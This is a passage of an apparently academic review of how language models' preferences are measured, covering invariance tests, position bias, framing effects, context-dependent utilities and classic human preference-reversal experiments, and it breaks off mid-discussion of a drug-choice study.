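Invariance requires a preference between two outcomes to stay the same when they are reordered, relabeled, accurately translated or described in equivalent words. Adding a third option that is worse than both usually shouldn't change the preference either. An exception is when the third option gives information about the other two, as when a diner switches from salmon to steak after seeing frogs' legs on the menu and inferring that the restaurant is good.

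Other changes may reasonably alter the choice. An assistant that books a hotel for a student should pick a cheaper room than one that books for a company. Some changes should only push the choice one way. For example, if we improve an option, the model shouldn't become less likely to pick it.

If an answer changes when it shouldn't, the cause may be noise, a systematic bias, or a preference that depends on the context. A researcher can deal with sampling noise by repeating the prompt or reading the token probabilities. Rewording a prompt can add another kind of noise, because the effect of one wording on the probabilities may not predict the effect of the next, so she needs several versions of each change. For example, if a model's answers differ as much between two formal prompts as between a formal and an informal one, formality isn't the cause.

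A bias pushes a model's answers in the same direction whatever the outcomes are, as when the model favours the first option in every pair. If a preference depends on context, the model ranks particular outcomes differently when the context changes, and the new ranking should hold for new questions in the same context. The two can be hard to separate, because a model that favours pleasant words would also rank particular outcomes differently after a change of wording. Calling this a bias assumes that the words aren't part of the outcome.

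### What a high correlation can hide

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities they had fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed stable under changes that shouldn't matter. They translated the questions into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They changed capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typos. They reworded the question, for instance from "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?", and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with pairs such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2". They also placed the question after a long software log, in which the model had to fix a bug before choosing between two states of the world.

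The utilities were fitted again for each version, and the correlations between every two versions were high. Changing the temperature made almost no difference, with correlations above 0.99. GPT-4o's utilities were more sensitive to the number of answers collected per prompt, so some of the disagreement between versions is probably sampling noise. A researcher could measure this noise by running one version twice and using the correlation between the two runs as the ceiling for correlations between different versions.

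Mazeika and colleagues compared their correlations with those of randomly generated utilities. This is a weak baseline, because any two rankings that put a fall in poverty near the top and an asteroid strike near the bottom will correlate well. We saw earlier that a model's answers when playing Bernie Sanders and when playing Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, although the two politicians disagree on some issues.

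A high correlation also leaves room for many reversals. If the utilities from two versions have a correlation of r and jointly follow a normal distribution, the share of all pairs that the two versions rank in opposite orders is

$$\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

At a correlation of 0.99, the second version reverses 4.5% of pairs, or about 5,600 of the 124,750 pairs that 500 outcomes make. Most of the reversals are between outcomes with similar utilities. The table shows how often the second version reverses a pair, depending on the gap between the two outcomes' utilities in the first version, measured in standard deviations of the utilities.

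| Gap in the first version | Reversed at r = 0.95 | Reversed at r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1.6% | under 0.01% |
| All pairs | 10% | 4.5% |

The checks are therefore good evidence that GPT-4o's broad ranking doesn't depend on capital letters or the language of the question. They are much weaker evidence on whether the model would rank 100 patients from Japan above 100 from the United States in every version. For close pairs, the reversal rate is more informative than the correlation, because a few very good and very bad outcomes can keep the correlation high by themselves.

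### Six tests with investment portfolios

Buchanan and Foster used simpler outcomes that they could vary precisely. These were portfolios, each described by an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation, their measure of risk, between 10% and 55%. They presented pairs of portfolios to twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4, all run without step-by-step reasoning. They then scored each model from 0 to 1 on six tests, each based on an axiom of choice theory.

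| Test | What the model has to do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Put all its probability on the permitted letters | 0.758–1.000 |
| Monotonicity | Favour a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Favour x over z if it favours x over y and y over z | 0.857–1.000 |
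| Reflexivity | Treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.000–0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins them | 0.122–0.920 |

The first four scores are high, but the tests aren't equally hard. Any model that can read the numbers and prefers more money to less should pass the monotonicity test. The continuity test is difficult to fail because it covers only cases where the model has already ranked one end of the path above the reference portfolio and the other end below it. Transitivity is a better test. It covers only cases where the first two choices form a chain, so a model that answered at random would score about 0.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score, 0.857, and four models scored 1.000.

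Buchanan and Foster then asked their seven open models the same questions in two other wordings. One was a compact list of returns and standard deviations, and the other replaced words such as "choose" and "option" with "select" and "portfolio". All the models still passed the monotonicity test perfectly, and transitivity stayed at 0.89 or higher. But the fitted attitude to risk sometimes changed a great deal. Buchanan and Foster summarise it by a number β in the utility function

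$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in per cent. A higher β means a stronger dislike of risk. For Llama 3.1 8B, β was 0.0091 with the original wording, 0.0058 with the reworded sentences and 0.00015 with the compact list. With the original wording, raising a portfolio's standard deviation from 20% to 30% therefore took 4.6 points off its fitted utility, on a scale where an extra percentage point of return adds a little under one point. With the compact list it took off less than 0.1. The same model looked cautious or almost indifferent to risk depending on the layout of the question.

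This isn't sampling noise, because Buchanan and Foster read the logits directly. The selection of portfolios doesn't explain it either, since β only moved to 0.0096 when they kept the original wording and drew a new random set of pairs. The remaining explanation is the wording, but three wordings are too few to tell whether lists in general make this model less cautious or whether every new wording would give a different number. Testing several lists and several sets of sentences would settle it. Other models were steadier. For example, β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 for Gemma 4.

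Across the twelve models, β ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011, and Buchanan and Foster conclude that models from different companies would choose different portfolios. That comparison is reliable enough for Gemma 4, but Llama 3.1 8B's β differs as much between two layouts of the same question as it does between the most and least cautious models.

### Two identical portfolios

The reflexivity test offers the model the same portfolio twice, once as option A and once as option B. The score is 1 if the model gives both letters the same probability, and 0 if it always picks the same letter. The best score, 0.836, corresponds to a split of about 58–42 between the two letters. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite all scored 0.000.

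Buchanan and Foster argue that this bias has no economic consequence, because the model ends up with the same portfolio whichever letter it picks. For identical portfolios that is plainly true. But they also counted how often position decided choices between different portfolios, meaning that an open model picked the same place before and after they swapped the options:

- When one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, position never decided, in 1,260 comparisons.
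- When one portfolio had a higher return but also higher risk, position decided 14% of comparisons.
- When the fitted function gave both portfolios equal utility, position decided 42%.

In the last group, one could still say that choosing by position leaves the model no worse off by its own preferences, though the person whose money it is investing might care which portfolio she gets. The 14% is harder to dismiss, because those are the choices for which someone would need to know the model's attitude to risk.

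The reflexivity score is also a poor guide to how much position affects choices. Gemma 4 had the worst score and Llama 3.1 8B the best, yet position decided only 4.4% of Gemma 4's return-against-risk choices and 14.4% of Llama's, because Gemma 4 responds much more strongly to the portfolios themselves. Buchanan and Foster's estimates imply that listing a portfolio first sways Llama 3.1 8B about as much as adding five percentage points of return, while listing it second sways Gemma 4 less than adding half a point.

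As with the order effects in close pairs described earlier, a systematic bias towards one letter would produce this pattern, but the bias varies in strength. In choices between different portfolios, Gemma 4's bias averaged about 0.6 logits, which would split identical portfolios 64–36. A score of 0.000 requires a gap of more than 8 logits. The bias is evidently far stronger when the options are identical, which gives some support to the view that choosing the letter can be a way of saying "equal". But Qwen3 8B favoured the first option on average in one selection of portfolios and the second option in ten others, and a settled way of saying "equal" would presumably not depend on which portfolios were on offer.

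When models were allowed to reason before answering, the bias grew in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way, and in Qwen3 8B it also changed direction. None of the four had more than 9 billion parameters, so larger models may well do better.

### Adding an option

The last of the six tests adds a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the first two. No sensible investor would pick it, and adding it shouldn't change the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. The score depends on how much those odds change. The best score in the group, 0.920, means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2 in either direction. The worst, 0.122, means a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even split into 94–6.

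Models rarely scored well on this test, but a low score partly reflects how decisive a model is. Among the seven open models, the three that responded most weakly to differences in return had the three highest scores. A model that always split its choices evenly would get a perfect score, because its odds would never change. Buchanan and Foster also trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B towards the same, nearly risk-neutral utility function, varying only how strongly a difference in utility should move the logits. The score fell from 0.95 at the weakest setting to 0.86 when they doubled the strength, and to 0.50 when they doubled it again.

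Some of the instability is still real. Buchanan and Foster noticed that models with a strong position bias also tended to do badly here, and suggest that the two failures have a related cause. If so, the third portfolio's effect should depend on where it appears in the list. If the third portfolio instead gave the model information, for example that the options in this market are generally poor, the effect should depend on the portfolio's quality, not its position. An experiment could vary both the position and the quality of the third portfolio.

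This matters more for the distances between utilities than for their order. A model can still favour x over y while its odds of choosing x fall from 15-to-1 to about even. Using those odds to measure how much better x is would give two very different answers.

A model's choice can depend on the number of options as well as their quality. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to help write 1,079 moral dilemmas, each with six possible actions expressing different moral concerns, such as care, fairness, authority or sanctity. They asked models whether to take each action on its own, then asked them to choose from sets of two, three and all six, in random order. When offered all six, every model mostly chose care and fairness, but some answers changed with the number of options.

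GPT-4o rarely chose the action that expressed sanctity when there were alternatives, but agreed to it fairly often when it was the only option. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because an action can be acceptable without being the best available. Llama 3 70B showed a stranger pattern, in which it often chose the action that expressed authority from a larger menu but turned it down when asked about it alone.

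A single ranking can explain this only if the model ranks doing none of the six actions above the one it picked from the menu. It should then also turn down every action it ranks lower. If it accepts one of those, no single ranking explains its answers. The model might instead treat "should you do this?" as a request to look for objections, and "which of these should you do?" as a request for the best of the list. That could be a bias in how it reads questions or a preference that depends on the question, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. These models date from 2024, and later ones may be more consistent.

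### Improving an option

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether changes that should matter moved the model's choices in the right direction. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and identified the feature that made each one good or bad. They then had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each outcome, producing seven-step "ladders" from least to most desirable. GPT-5.5 checked that each step was a real improvement, and 100 of the 146 ladders passed.

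They compared every step of every ladder with 30 other outcomes, asking 20 times about each pair, half in each order. Suppose a model picks the original outcome over some alternative half the time. It should pick the improved versions at least as often, and the weakened versions no more often. Ajayi and colleagues count a ladder as passing against a given alternative only if the model's rate of choosing it never falls from one step to the next. These are the pass rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models:

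| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model. The largest model was not the most consistent, which counts against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with scale, although three models from one company are a small sample.

These figures can be consistent with a cycle rate below 1% because that rate came mostly from outcomes far apart in the ranking, while the steps of a ladder are close together by design. A ladder also has six chances to fail. If drops were independent and equally likely at every step, a 41% pass rate would correspond to a drop at about one step in seven.

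Some of the drops could be noise. In one of Ajayi and colleagues' examples, a ladder fails because the rate falls from 50% to 48%. They set the temperature to zero, which should make the ten answers in each order nearly identical. If it did, most rates would be close to 0%, 50% or 100%, and a drop would mean that, in at least one order, the model stopped choosing the outcome after it was improved. But other researchers said they avoided the GPT-5 family because its models don't support a temperature of zero, so it is unclear how steady the answers were.

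The test is too lenient in one respect, because it passes a model whose choices don't change along the ladder. A model that always answers "A" would choose the ladder's outcome half the time at every step and pass on all 100 ladders. Ajayi and colleagues also ask models to compare the steps of a ladder with each other, and test whether utilities fitted to some of the choices predict the rest better when the steps are in their true order than when they are shuffled.

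If a drop persists when the researcher repeats the question, the model is most likely responding to something in the wording of that step other than the feature that improved. Sampling noise wouldn't persist, and context can't explain the drop because it is the same at every step. The researcher could test this explanation by wording each step in several ways. If the drop occurs at the same step in every wording, it may reflect a real preference against the change.

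### One vote described in two ways

The closest counterpart to the disease problem is an experiment by Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*. They asked 82 models from 11 families, including Claude, GPT, Llama and Qwen, to imagine voting for A or B. Everyone who votes A is safe, but those who vote B die unless about half of all voters choose B.

In the first version of the prompt, which describes the vote from the individual's side, you survive if you choose A, but die if you choose B and fewer than 50% of people do the same. In the second, which describes results for the group, those who choose B die if more than 50% choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50% choose B. Each model answered each version 20 times. B made up 4.3% of the answers to the first version and 68.8% of the answers to the second.

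The effect is too large to be noise, and a constant preference for one letter can't explain it, because A and B mean the same thing in both versions. The effect varied by model family, from a rise of 10 percentage points for the three DeepSeek models to a complete reversal for the three Mistral models, which never answered "B" to the first version and always did to the second.

It is a bias only if the two versions are equivalent, as Wang and Zhang say they are. The wording differs slightly, since only the first version covers an exact tie and the second never says outright that people who vote A survive. More importantly, the best vote depends on what everyone else does. Someone who reads that everyone will survive if most people choose B may expect other readers to choose B too, which makes B safer for her and makes her vote more likely to help. Someone who reads the first version may expect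 nearly everyone to choose A, in which case voting B would kill her without saving anyone. So she could vote differently in the two cases even if her preferences about who lives and dies were the same.

The disease problem doesn't have this difficulty, because the number of survivors doesn't depend on how other people answer. Wang and Zhang could remove the difficulty from their experiment by stating in both prompts what share of the other voters will choose B. If the gap between the versions remained, it would be a framing effect in the strict sense. If it disappeared, the models would have been using the wording as evidence of how others would vote, and a utility function over outcomes could fit all their answers.

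### The same question in a different task

Companies usually have language models write, recommend or carry out a task, and the models make choices along the way. They rarely ask the models directly which state of the world is better. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether a model's preferences stay the same across such tasks. They told each of five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and had to choose between two options to complete it. In a fifth, neutral condition, they asked the question without a task. The models could always reason briefly before answering, and they made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

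In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people, and two were factual (which is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy). For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the results differed between each pair of contexts. The difference was significant in 37% of the 300 tests, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 tests, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive, with 15.

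All five models ranked countries of the Global South higher than usual when writing for a video blog, and lower than usual in the neutral condition. The neutral condition was therefore another context, with results towards one end of the range, rather than an average of the others or a way of removing context.

The second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes in each context. The broad order stayed the same, but the order within a category of similar outcomes often changed, much as we would expect from the table of reversals. Exchange rates, such as those between lives in different regions, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size would change a rate of ten to one into about four to one or twenty-five to one.

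The size of this shift in preference depends, as before, on the slope of the logarithmic curve. With a variance of 1 for each outcome, a factor of 2.47 would move an even split to about 53–47 if the slope is 0.1, and to 74–26 if it is 1. Researchers who want to know how much the context changed the model's preferences should therefore look first at the choice probabilities, then at the exchange rates.

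Trhlik and colleagues report that the differences between contexts were much larger than those from rewording the prompt or changing the temperature. The contexts also moved different models in the same direction, so the differences are unlikely to be noise. This result is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that a software log made little difference. The log was unrelated to the question that followed, whereas a news article or a video script gives the model a reason to choose one option over the other.

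In these cases it is less clear whether the model is picking the option it prefers or the one that suits the piece. A writer might call Brazil cooler than Switzerland in a video script and decline to say so in a school essay, without having changed her mind about either country. Trhlik and colleagues chose writing tasks because these don't tell the model to act as someone else, but they acknowledge that a video script makes it speak in the user's voice. Suiting the piece is a less convincing explanation for the factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about life expectancy differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts. With so many answers, a small shift can be significant, and the overall gap between North and South hardly moved on the factual traits. But some of the change must have been error, because life expectancy doesn't depend on who the reader is.

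A researcher could separate these possibilities by writing several prompts for each kind of task. If utilities fitted under one news prompt predict choices under another news prompt better than utilities fitted under a video-script prompt do, the model has something like a separate ranking for news, and the rule for when it applies doesn't depend on the answers. The researcher could also let the model finish the article and then ask which option it would choose if nobody were going to read the article. If the ranking returns to the one from the neutral question, the model was choosing for its readers.

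### Choosing a hotel room for someone else

In a study of hotel bookings, some of the context was meant to change the model's choices. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models choose between two rooms on a user's behalf, in 240 pairs. The rooms differed in price, view, floor, minibar and a few other features. From the choices they estimated the model's *willingness to pay* for each feature, which is the rise in price that would exactly cancel its appeal:

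$$\text{willingness to pay} = -\frac{\text{effect of the feature on utility}}{\text{effect of one extra dollar on utility}}$$

Suppose a harbour view adds 0.6 to a room's utility and each extra Hong Kong dollar subtracts 0.002. The model would then pay up to 0.6/0.002, or 300, dollars more for the view. Unlike a raw gap in logits, this ratio stays the same if a new wording makes the model twice as decisive, because both effects double. A change in the ratio therefore suggests that the trade-off itself has changed, unless the effect of price is close to zero, where a small error in estimating it can change the ratio greatly.

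The models generally paid more for features than guests had in an earlier study of a Hong Kong hotel. Their willingness to pay rose when the prompt described a business traveller whose company was covering everything, or listed past bookings in which the user took the more expensive room. It fell for a student on a budget and for a user who had always taken the cheaper room. This dependence on context is welcome because the model is supposed to apply the user's preferences, and it would be more worrying if the estimates didn't change.

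Reusens and colleagues also paraphrased and lengthened the prompt, swapped the rooms, and changed the currency and the temperature. They report that such changes affect the estimates, though none of them gives the model information about the user. A paraphrase should not change the willingness to pay, and a change of currency should change it only by the exchange rate. If it falls, after conversion, when prices are in US dollars instead of Hong Kong dollars, the model is probably responding to the size of the numbers.

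These results cover only Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reusens and colleagues also tried four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B, but left them out because the fitted functions explained their choices poorly, they tended to pick the first room whatever it offered, and some estimates implied that they preferred higher prices. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and a simple utility function explained 89% of the variation in its logit gaps after position bias was removed from each pair. The portfolios had two features, while the hotel rooms had seven. Either this difference or the correction for position bias might explain why a utility function fitted the model's choices well in one experiment and not in the other. Running the hotel questions with the same correction would show which.

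## Experiments that compare ways of asking

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) illustrates a preference reversal with two bets, each worth about $4.47 on average. One pays $4.75 with a 94% chance, and the other pays $23.50 with a 19% chance. Most people pick the $4.75 bet when they choose between them, but put a higher price on the $23.50 bet when they value each separately.

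A utility function fitted to these people's choices would rank the likely small prize higher, but one fitted to their prices would rank the unlikely large prize higher. A researcher with only one kind of data could not detect the conflict. Rewording the choice might not expose it either, because people would still be choosing. Most of the utilities described so far come from forced choices, so it matters whether a different task would give the same ones.

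### Choosing and pricing

*Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments with 261 male students. The students chose one bet from each pair and later bid for each bet separately. Each pair had a safer bet, with a higher chance of winning, and a long shot, with a larger prize. Some students bid as sellers and others as buyers, and some played the bets for real while others received an hourly wage. Students who had chosen the safer bet in a pair often bid more for the long shot. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, a later paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic, reports the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on average.

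Preference reversals were awkward for economists, who expect choices and prices to reflect the same preferences. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (David Grether and Charles Plott, 1979) describes its experiments as designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. According to Collins and James (2015), the reversals persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes of method. Cox and Grether made them rarer in 1996, but only by having people value the bets in markets with several participants, which changes the task again.

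*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 323 earlier experiments. In 232 of them (72%), a larger share of people chose the safer option than gave valuations that favoured it.

### Why the two answers might differ

One possibility is that both answers are accurate and the preferences themselves are circular. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. Taken at face value, these answers mean that she prefers the safer bet to the long shot, values the long shot the same as $6, prefers $6 to $4, and values $4 the same as the safer bet. No utility function fits these preferences. A researcher can test for this circle using choices alone. If her preferences are circular, the person should choose the safer bet over the long shot, the long shot over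 a sure $5, and a sure $5 over the safer bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed instead that the form of the answer changes how much weight people give to each part of a bet. In their account, a person naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downward, while choosing has no such starting point. She would have to come down by about $19 to reach the average value of the $23.50 bet, but by less than 30 cents for the $4.75 bet. If she adjusts too little, she puts a higher price on the long shot.

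Others in this tradition concluded, more radically, that people have no stable preference between the bets until someone asks, and then construct one to suit the question. This claim is hard to test by itself because it is compatible with almost any difference between tasks. It becomes testable when a theorist specifies how people construct the preference, and the proposal about starting points is one attempt at that.

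### When options are hard to compare

Shubatt and Yang explain the reversals without giving up stable preferences. They assume that people know what they want but have trouble comparing options that involve trade-offs. The ease of comparing x and y rises with the ratio

$$\frac{|v_x - v_y|}{d(x, y)}$$

where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the options' values and d measures how different their features are. For bets, we line up each option's possible results from worst to best and take the average gap between them. The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good all the way along, so that there is no trade-off.

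If we assume for simplicity that utility equals money, both bets are worth about 47 cents more than a sure $4. The $23.50 bet pays $4 less than the sure sum in 81% of cases and $19.50 more in the other 19%, so the average gap is $6.95. Dividing the 47 cents by that gap gives a ratio of 0.07. The $4.75 bet pays $4 less in 6% of cases and 75 cents more in the rest. Its average gap is 95 cents and its ratio is 0.49, so it is much easier to compare with money.

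In a choice between two options, the difficulty only adds noise, and people still pick the better one more than half the time. In Shubatt and Yang's experiments, people value a bet by going through a list of sure sums and choosing between each sum and the bet. But if they can't tell where the bet belongs on the list, their answer moves towards the middle. A list for the $23.50 bet might run from nothing to $23.50, which would raise its price towards $11.75. A list for the $4.75 bet would end at $4.75, so its price would probably move down, if it moved at all.

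This predicts that the reversal will disappear if people value the bets in something other than money. Shubatt and Yang had 151 people both choose between low-risk and high-risk bets and value each bet separately, in random order. Some gave values in money, and others gave the chance of winning $24 that they considered as good as the bet. The choices favoured the low-risk bets, and so did the values given as chances, but the values given in money favoured the high-risk bets. An experiment with 152 people and delayed payments, such as $8.25 in 30 days or $27 in 750 days, gave the same pattern. The choices and the values given in days of delay favoured the earlier payments, but the values given in money favoured the later ones.

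However, these results don't rule out Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation. Someone answering with a probability might start from the bet's chance of winning, 94% or 19%, which would also favour the safer bet. People's reported uncertainty is better evidence for the comparison account. Those who valued the bets in money reported 56% more uncertainty about the high-risk bets than about the low-risk ones, while those who valued them as chances reported 16% less. Shortening the price list would be a further test. If the list for the $23.50 bet stopped at $10, the comparison account predicts that answers would be pulled towards $5, whereas under Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation people would still start from the $23.50 prize.

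### How much noise can explain

Noise alone can make choices and prices disagree, even if it doesn't push either of them in a particular direction. Suppose a bet is worth v to someone, and we want to know whether she prefers it to a sure sum y. With normally distributed errors, the probabilities that her choice and her stated price favour the sure sum are

$$P_{\text{choice}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{y - v}{\sigma_c}\right) \qquad P_{\text{price}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{y - v}{\sigma_p}\right)$$

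where $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_p$ are the sizes of the errors in choosing and pricing. If the bet is worth $6 to her, the sure sum is $5, and the errors are $2 in choosing and $1 in pricing, she chooses the sure sum 31% of the time but states a price below $5 only 16% of the time. A hundred people like her would produce the usual finding, that choices look more cautious than prices, although all of them have the same stable preference for the bet. O'Donoghue and colleagues estimate that choices really are about twice as variable as valuations.

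But symmetric errors can't put the two probabilities on opposite sides of one half. If she prefers the bet, she should favour it more than half the time in both tasks. The same rule holds for a whole group if preferences are also spread symmetrically and don't depend on the errors. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that 45% of the 323 experiments broke this rule, but only 20% broke it by more than sampling error could explain.

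That is only weakly reassuring, because half of all possible pairs of shares obey the rule. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore also looked at two recent studies that collected both a choice and a valuation from the same people, 68,448 times in all. Assuming normal distributions, they could reject stable average preferences in roughly 80% of 84 sets of questions. But choices were more cautious than valuations in only about half of the sets. Choices tended to be more cautious when people compared a sure sum with a bet that had two possible results, while valuations tended to be more cautious when the bet had three. The assumption of normality might explain some of the rejections, since the valuations weren't symmetric.

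Shubatt and Yang's results suggest that symmetric noise alone doesn't explain the reversals. The reversals appeared in median valuations as well as in averages, and symmetric errors around a stable value shouldn't move the median. The preferences could still have been stable, because a bias that pulls valuations towards the middle of a list can distort measurements of stable preferences.

### What a utility from one task would mean

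The explanations disagree about what a researcher learns if she fits a utility function to only one kind of answer.

| Explanation | Utility fitted to choices | Utility fitted to prices |
|---|---|---|
| Circular preferences | Fits until the questions include a circle | Gives a ranking that some choices contradict |
| Weights depend on the form of the answer | Reflects the weights used in choosing | Gives too much weight to the size of the prize |
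| Preferences constructed on the spot | Describes choosing only | Describes pricing only |
| Hard comparisons | Right order for each pair, distorted distances | Distorted towards the middle of the price list |
| Symmetric noise | Right order, given enough answers | Right order, given enough answers |

Stated prices can make preferences look more coherent than they are. If a person states one price for each option, the options can always be ranked by price. A researcher who collected prices this way from a language model would find no cycles, even if the model picked each price at random.

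Hard comparisons also affect the distances between utilities fitted to choices. In the example above, both bets are worth 47 cents more than a sure $4, but people would pick the $4.75 bet over the $4 more reliably because it is easier to compare. A softmax or equal-variance Thurstonian model fitted to these choices would therefore place the $4.75 bet above the $23.50 one. If the sure amount were $5, the model would place the $4.75 bet below the $23.50 one. Moderate utility models, such as Shubatt and Yang's model of choice, avoid this error by allowing some pairs to be harder to compare than others.

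### Ratings and choices in language models

Language models can rate outcomes as easily as they can choose between them. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. The models also chose between a sure option and an even gamble over the same sums.

Two models, GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5, rated the sums in three ways: each in a separate prompt, one at a time with their earlier ratings in view, or all together. Marks and Vollberg fitted curves in which the strength of the rating is proportional to the sum raised to a power ρ. If ρ is 1, doubling the sum doubles the strength of the rating, and if ρ is close to 0, the rating hardly depends on the sum.

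| How the models gave ratings | ρ | Rating of £12 divided by rating of £0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each sum alone | about 0.16–0.20 | about 2 |
| One at a time, earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | about 4–10 |
| All sums together | 0.87–0.98 | about 35–55 |

£12 is 60 times £0.20, so the ratings were close to proportional only when the models could see all the sums. This may be because a model shown only £12 has no information about whether the next question will be about £1 or £1 million, and so has little basis for deciding how many of its 50 points to use. Larger gains mostly got higher ratings in every case, so the method hardly affected the order of the gains, but it almost entirely determined the distances between their ratings.

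When models rated each sum alone, they also usually rated gains more intensely than equal losses. On average, Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of up to £2 at 76% of the way to the top of the scale, but losses of £6 to £12 at 51% of the way to the bottom. Treated as utilities, these ratings would make an even chance of winning £1 or losing £10 attractive. But Gemini 3 Flash was one of five models that gambled on at most 10% of the trials where the gamble had a lower expected value than the sure option. In the choices of all nine post-trained models (those trained further to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant), losses weighed between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as equal gains, compared with the usual figure of about 2 for people.

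Marks and Vollberg also tested whether a model's own ratings explained its choices better than utilities based on money, and found that they didn't reliably do so. Fitting a utility function to the isolated ratings alone would therefore have led to wrong conclusions about what these models choose. The rating question was about feelings, and a person could expect a loss to hurt only a little and still refuse to risk it, so this mismatch isn't a preference reversal in the classic sense.

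### Three readings of one answer

Even a single multiple-choice question can give different values, depending on how the researcher reads the answer. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important family is in life. One method takes the probabilities of the option letters. Another takes the probability of the full answer, such as "A. Very important", adjusted for length. The third samples several written answers and counts them.

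The three methods can give different results for mundane reasons. The second depends on the probability the model assigns to an option's words as well as its letter. The third can miss rare answers. Shen and colleagues note that an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a temperature of 0.7. All three methods gave noticeably different values when Shen and colleagues changed the style of the prompt, the order of the options or their labels.

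They then compared the values with the models' ratings of concrete actions. In one scenario, a character's spouse suggests moving their elderly parents into the couple's home. The character can agree or suggest assisted living nearby, and the model rates each action separately. Across such scenarios, the models' survey answers correlated only weakly with their ratings, so the answers are a poor guide to how these models judge actions. That need not mean the models are inconsistent, since someone to whom family is very important might still think her parents would be better off in assisted living. GPT-4-turbo wrote the scenarios and GPT-4 checked them, so the link between each action and each value is also a language model's judgement.

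### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' answers to general questions with their choices in specific scenarios. They call the answers stated preferences and the choices revealed preferences, although both are responses to questions about imaginary cases. They wrote 23 general questions, reworded each ten times, and counted how often a model endorsed a principle and how often its choices in related scenarios agreed with that principle. The average gap between the two shares was 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1's gap was 100 points.

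The gaps are large, but many may not be contradictions. One general question is whether people prioritise physical attractiveness over financial success when choosing partners. In the scenario that follows, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and must say whether he likes Veronica, who earns more, or Flora, who is better looking. A model could believe that most people care more about looks and still pick Veronica, because the general question wasn't about Peter.

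In another case, the general question is whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. The scenarios ask whether a self-driving car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians and hit one or two other people instead. Swerving can be acceptable without being what the car should do, and a second victim is a reason to change the answer. A better comparison would ask for the same judgement both times. For example, the general question could be whether a car should swerve to hit one person instead of five, and the scenario could add a street, names and a time of day. If the answer then changed, Gu and colleagues would have stronger evidence that a model's general answer doesn't determine its answers in particular cases.

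### Named reasons and fitted weights

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, kept the options fixed and asked models for both a choice and the main reason for it. In one set of questions, models chose between two drugs described as low, medium or high in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each drug was better than the other in at least one respect. The answer had to give the chosen drug and the attribute that mattered most, as in "A. Safety."

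From 400 such problems, each shown in four versions, Freedman and Toni estimated how much weight a model gives to each attribute:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f\,(x_f^A - x_f^B)$$

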